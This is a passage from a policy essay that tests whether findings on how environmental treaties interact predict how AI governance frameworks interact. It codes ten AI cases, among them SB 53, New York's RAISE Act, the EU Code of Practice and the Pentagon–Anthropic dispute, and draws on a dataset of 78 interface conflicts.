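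The United States has not refused all cooperation. Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with it in the same month (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026). In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called for an American-led coalition to set AI rules (PYMNTS, *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*, 2026). The United States might prefer such a coalition to a UN institution because it would choose the members and could keep China out.

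American resistance has redirected AI talks before. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. Cihon and colleagues record that the United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019 and that the talks then moved to the OECD.

The governments behind the Finnish–Norwegian call could go ahead without the United States, as supporters of the landmine ban did. That would work for some of the institution's tasks. Twenty countries can write a common testing standard or a form for incident reports, and developers that want to sell there may follow it. But those countries cannot verify what happens inside American data centres unless the American government or the companies let inspectors in. A meeting called because a model had crossed a dangerous threshold would also achieve little if the country that hosts the developer stayed away. The institution could start with standards and reports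 and add verification only when the countries with the leading developers join, which would fit the modular design that Cihon and colleagues suggested.

Supporters of a faster approach can reply that institutions take years to build, so waiting for Washington could mean having nothing ready when its position changes. Britain's last G20 presidency offers some encouragement. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, leaders meeting in London created the Financial Stability Board without a treaty, by giving an existing forum of financial officials more members and a broader mandate. Stan reported that the board's chair warned G20 finance ministers around the start of September 2026 that AI-driven cyberattacks were the most immediate threat to financial stability.

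Governments could enlarge the network of AI testing institutes in the same way, and the United States already belongs to it. But the United States wanted a stronger financial body in 2009 because its banks had just failed.

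## How far the environmental record predicts the AI record

Whether governments need a new AI institution depends partly on how the existing frameworks affect one another. If they mostly help one another, as environmental agreements do, a new institution would have fewer problems to fix. The table below shows ten AI cases, coded with the main questions that Oberthür and Gehring asked the specialists who coded their 163 cases.

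The author chose the ten cases and coded them as an illustration. They are too small and selective a sample for statistical analysis. Asterisks mark entries that two coders could reasonably code differently.

| Source | Target | Mechanism | Same policy field | Intended | Effect on target | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | California's SB 53 | Cognitive | Yes | No | Helps | None |
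| California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Cognitive* | Yes | Yes | Helps* | New York adds a shorter deadline |
| New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | Cognitive | Yes | No | Helps | None |
| California's SB 53 | Company frameworks | Behavioural* | Yes | Yes | Helps* | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Google DeepMind's framework | Commitment | Yes | Yes | Helps* | None |
| Late European standards | AI Act's high-risk rules | None fits well* | Yes | No | Hinders | Legislators set new dates |
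| US export directive of June 2026 | EU Code of Practice | Behavioural | No | No | Hinders* | None known |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Anthropic's limits on military use | None fits well* | No | Yes | Hinders* | Lawsuits |
| US tariff threats | AI Act | None fits well* | No | Yes | Hinders* | EU refuses to negotiate its digital laws |
| California's unfair competition law | OpenAI's safety policy | Behavioural* | No | Yes | Helps* | None yet |

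Seven of the ten effects are open to dispute. SB 53 helped the RAISE Act if the alternative was a veto, but hindered it if the alternative was New York's stricter original bill. A strict coder would also want evidence that developers now follow their frameworks more closely because of SB 53. Google may have had its own reasons to add manipulation to its framework, and no court has ruled on California's case against OpenAI.

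The harm that other policy fields do to safety rules is just as uncertain. Nobody has documented an evaluator who lost access to a model because of the export directive, and Anthropic kept its conditions despite pressure from the Pentagon. The effect of tariff threats is hard to separate from that of Europe's own worries about competitiveness. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance systems, nevertheless treats as fact that American pressure for deregulation has influenced how the EU carries out the AI Act.

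Three cases fit none of the environmental mechanisms well. The standards hindered the AI Act by being late, not because anyone had learned a lesson, accepted an obligation or changed their conduct. The Pentagon and the White House used pressure. An older list of pathways by the political scientist Olav Schram Stokke, which Gehring and Oberthür summarise, would cover pressure better because it includes "utilitarian" interaction, in which a decision in one institution makes options in another more or less advantageous. But Oberthür and Gehring studied only negotiated rules, not tariff threats, so their results offer little guidance on what happens when one government pressures another, or a company.

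The table has no row for President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, because California, New York and Illinois kept or passed their frontier AI laws anyway, and the definition of interaction excludes failed attempts. Any collection of cases that uses this definition, including the environmental one, will therefore understate how often people try to disrupt other frameworks.

### How the three predictions fare

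If frameworks with the same aim mostly help one another, more than half of the interactions between them should be helpful. Six rows concern frameworks in the same field. A generous coder would count five of them as helpful, or 83 percent, which is close to the environmental figure. A strict coder would drop SB 53's effect on company frameworks and the Code's effect on Google DeepMind for lack of proof, and would count the RAISE Act as a loss. Only two of the remaining four cases would then be helpful, which is not more than half, so the prediction would fail. The evidence is too thin to choose between these results.

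A count of cases also doesn't show how much each one matters. The late standards are the only harmful same-field case whose effect coders should agree on. They contributed to a 16-month delay, and companies can keep selling many of the systems that reach the market during it. This probably hurt the AI Act more than borrowing parts of New York's law will help Illinois.

Three of the four cross-field rows show harm, which fits the prediction that frameworks from different fields mostly clash, but a coder who insisted on proof of an effect would remove all four. The selection also favours conflict, because disputes with the Pentagon and the White House make the news. A search for less publicised cases would probably find some that show help. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, agreed in 2026 to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft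 and xAI before release. It already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. National security is one purpose of these tests, but they could also supply some of the outside testing that safety frameworks call for.

Two of the four harmful cases were deliberate, whereas deliberate disruption was rare in the environmental collection. This fits the editors' expectation that it would be more common in competitive fields.

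It is too early to judge the prediction that authorities will leave most available synergies unused, because under its terms they have two years to act after a public proposal. So far, none of the six helpful cases in the table has drawn a joint response, which resembles the environmental pattern. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes how organisations often treat ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, as three separate compliance tasks, and keep separate AI system inventories, risk lists and monitoring reports for each. NIST has published "crosswalks", tables that match its framework to international standards. These are useful, but they would not count as joint action because NIST acted alone.

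The AI cases show a different mix of mechanisms from the environmental ones. Three of the ten AI cases involve learning, compared with about one in ten in the environmental study. The choice of cases may explain this difference, because a copied statute leaves easy-to-find matching text, while a treaty negotiator who borrows an idea may leave no record. Only one AI case involves interaction through commitment, compared with about 40 percent of the environmental cases. This second difference is more likely to last than the first, because interaction through commitment requires a participant who belongs to both frameworks. Google DeepMind meets this requirement because Google signed the Code and DeepMind writes its own framework.

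### Conflicts outside environmental policy

A larger set of cases from other fields can test some of the environmental findings. *Managing regime complexity* (Fuß, Kreuder-Sonnen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 78 "interface conflicts" that began between 1970 and 2018. In each conflict, at least two parties took incompatible positions and justified them with rules or norms from different international institutions. For example, governments disagreed about whether to suspend patents on AIDS drugs in developing countries. One side could cite the WTO's intellectual property rules, and the other could cite the World Health Organization's principle that people should have access to essential medicines.

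An overlap does not qualify if only outside observers regard it as a conflict. The researchers mention the World Bank and the newer Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as a likely example, since the parties seem to see the two banks as complementary.

Six research projects supplied the cases. The largest began with 67 academic articles on overlapping institutions and found 48 overlaps and 41 conflicts. The other five projects added 37 conflicts from fields they were already studying, including drug control, African security and the internet. Nobody knows how many such conflicts exist, so the researchers could not draw a representative sample.

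Coders divided the handling of each conflict into up to three phases. They called a phase cooperative if the parties followed agreed procedures or accommodated each other at least somewhat, and uncooperative if each side tried to win without doing either. They also recorded who gained and whether the institutions became better integrated or more fragmented. In the largest project, team members coded five cases twice, independently, and agreed 84 percent of the time.

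| Result | Number of conflicts |
|---|---|
| The last phase was cooperative | 59 of 78 |
| The last phase was cooperative, where someone had created the overlap deliberately | 26 of 41 |
| The last phase was cooperative, where the overlap was unintended | 33 of 37 |
| The institutions became better integrated | 46 of 77 |
| One side received at least two-thirds of the gains or costs | 54 of 78 |
| A lopsided outcome favoured the most powerful party | 21 of 51 |

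These results broadly support the view in Kreuder-Sonnen and Zürn's *After fragmentation* (2020), an article from the same research group, that such conflicts are not inevitable and can be managed. But "cooperative" is used broadly here. The WTO case over the EU's approval of genetically modified crops counts because both sides followed the WTO's procedures. Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon would also count by that standard.

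Institutions became better integrated after 45 of the 58 conflicts that ended cooperatively, but after only 1 of the 19 that did not. Part of this link between cooperation and integration comes from the definitions, because the coding rules treat the creation of lasting cooperative procedures as a sign of integration. Fuß and colleagues present the link mainly as a check that their coding makes sense.

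More surprisingly, they found that the United States came out ahead in only 9 of the 18 lopsided conflicts in which it was the most powerful party. Support from courts or other experts was a better guide to who would win. The side with more support from campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations won 10 of 18 conflicts when a third party such as a court took part, but only 4 of 18 when none did. The numbers are small, and conflicts that reach a court may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the findings give people who want stricter AI rules some reason to seek independent forums for settling disputes.

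Most of the 78 conflicts were between what the researchers call different spheres of authority, such as health and trade. This is consistent with the prediction about different policy fields but cannot confirm it, because the dataset contains only conflicts. It does not show how many overlaps between fields cause no trouble, or whether frameworks with the same aim usually help one another. The dataset is also not fully independent of the environmental record, since it includes the disputes over genetically modified crops and whaling.

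Probably none of the ten AI cases would qualify for the dataset, because the parties rely mainly on domestic law, EU law or company policy. The closest cases are nine conflicts over internet governance, mostly about privacy and control of online content. In these, the United States and its allies oppose Russia and China, which want more state control. Researchers could check whether governments handled these nine less cooperatively than the other conflicts in the dataset. Zürn, Kreuder-Sonnen and Fuß (2024) published the revised data as *Interface Conflicts 2.0*, which is free to download.

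### Companies, shared members and higher authorities

Environmental treaties bind governments, whereas many AI frameworks bind companies, and companies wrote some of them. Lessons about side effects should still carry over fairly well, because companies were always part of the environmental record. Behavioural interaction, which accounts for about half of the 163 cases, usually involves companies or citizens, such as the refrigerant factories that earned climate credits.

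Lessons about commitments carry over less well. Even the EU laws at the centre of the 2006 study were directives, which national governments have to write into their own law. The AI Act is a regulation, and *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that regulations bind companies directly. A developer can also rewrite its own safety framework alone, which a government cannot do with a treaty.

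Environmental treaties often have nearly the same members, who can carry a concern from one conference to another. The best argument that this could also happen with AI frameworks is that they involve many of the same companies and campaign groups. Tallberg and colleagues describe AI development as concentrated in a handful of companies in the United States, China and Europe. CSIS adds that many of the same campaign groups worked on both the EU's Code and the American state bills, some with money from the same philanthropic funders. These companies and groups are well placed to spread ideas but less able to reconcile conflicting aims, because they have no vote on the laws and each company will mainly press its own concerns.

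Large companies do not always coordinate internally. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a company's security staff may handle ISO/IEC 42001, its engineers the NIST framework and its lawyers the AI Act. This division of work makes the AI record more like the environmental one. Shared membership often did less for environmental treaties than it might have, because a government could send one ministry to the climate talks and another to the biodiversity talks.

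Congress's power to displace state laws is a more serious difference, because no environmental treaty can displace another. Gehring and Oberthür similarly distinguish the EU and national political systems, which have common institutions that can deal with conflicts between their rules, from international institutions, which mostly have to adjust to one another piece by piece.

Despite several attempts, Congress has not yet displaced the state AI laws, so state and federal officials have to adjust to each other much as treaty bodies do. The comparison is therefore fair for 2025 and 2026, but a single vote in Congress could make it obsolete. The interface conflicts dataset offers little evidence on this point because only nine of its cases are between different levels of government. Most of those nine concern security in Africa, and Fuß and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from them.

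American law on car emissions is probably a better guide to preemption than any treaty. The federal Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own standards for new cars, but it lets California ask for a waiver and lets other states copy California's rules. This allowed stricter standards to spread for decades, but in 2025 Congress voted to cancel three of California's waivers.

### Speed, rivalry and measurement

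AI rules can change before anyone has measured their effects. EU legislators postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules days before they were due to apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the US government's main AI instrument changed twice in fifteen months. Researchers needed several years of factory data to study the side effects of climate credits, and an AI rule may not stay in place long enough for a similar study.

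Fast change also lets researchers see some results sooner. New York adopted much of California's text within three months, while the ozone treaty's members took 29 years to agree on limits for HFCs. A rule can also keep influencing others after it is revoked. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the state laws still use its computing threshold. Coders can handle the speed by dating each entry and recoding a case after a major amendment. They will have more trouble with slow effects, such as a gradual weakening of company promises.

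Rivalry is a stronger reason to doubt that the environmental record predicts the AI record. Governments and companies compete for an advantage in AI, but few compete over protecting wetlands. Defenders of the comparison can point out that environmental talks had rivals too, such as exporters and importers of modified crops. The interface conflicts are also concentrated in trade, human rights and security, yet most ended cooperatively.

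But cooperation was less common where the overlap was deliberate. Of those 41 conflicts, 15 ended without cooperation, compared with 4 of the 37 where the overlap was unintended. Germany's campaign for a renewable energy agency shows that deliberate overlap can be useful, so these figures don't count against every new body. However, if rival powers founded competing AI organisations to get around each other's rules, the lower rate of cooperation would be the more realistic starting estimate.

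AI safety also lacks an agreed measure. Scientists can check whether the ozone layer is recovering by measuring the ozone in it. CSIS cites several scorecards for AI developers, but they grade different things on different scales. On one that tracks the Seoul commitments, Anthropic received a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. These grades describe how companies behave, not how dangerous their models are. CSIS also cites a warning in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards. A developer could therefore keep every promise in its framework and still release a dangerous model.

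The ozone layer, however, is an unusually easy case. Biodiversity has no single agreed measure, but the specialists in the 2006 study could still judge whether one agreement had helped or hindered another. Researchers can do the same for AI with dated incident reports, audits and successive versions of company frameworks. For example, they could find out whether New York's 72-hour deadline had sped up reports in California, even if they could not tell whether faster reporting had prevented any harm.
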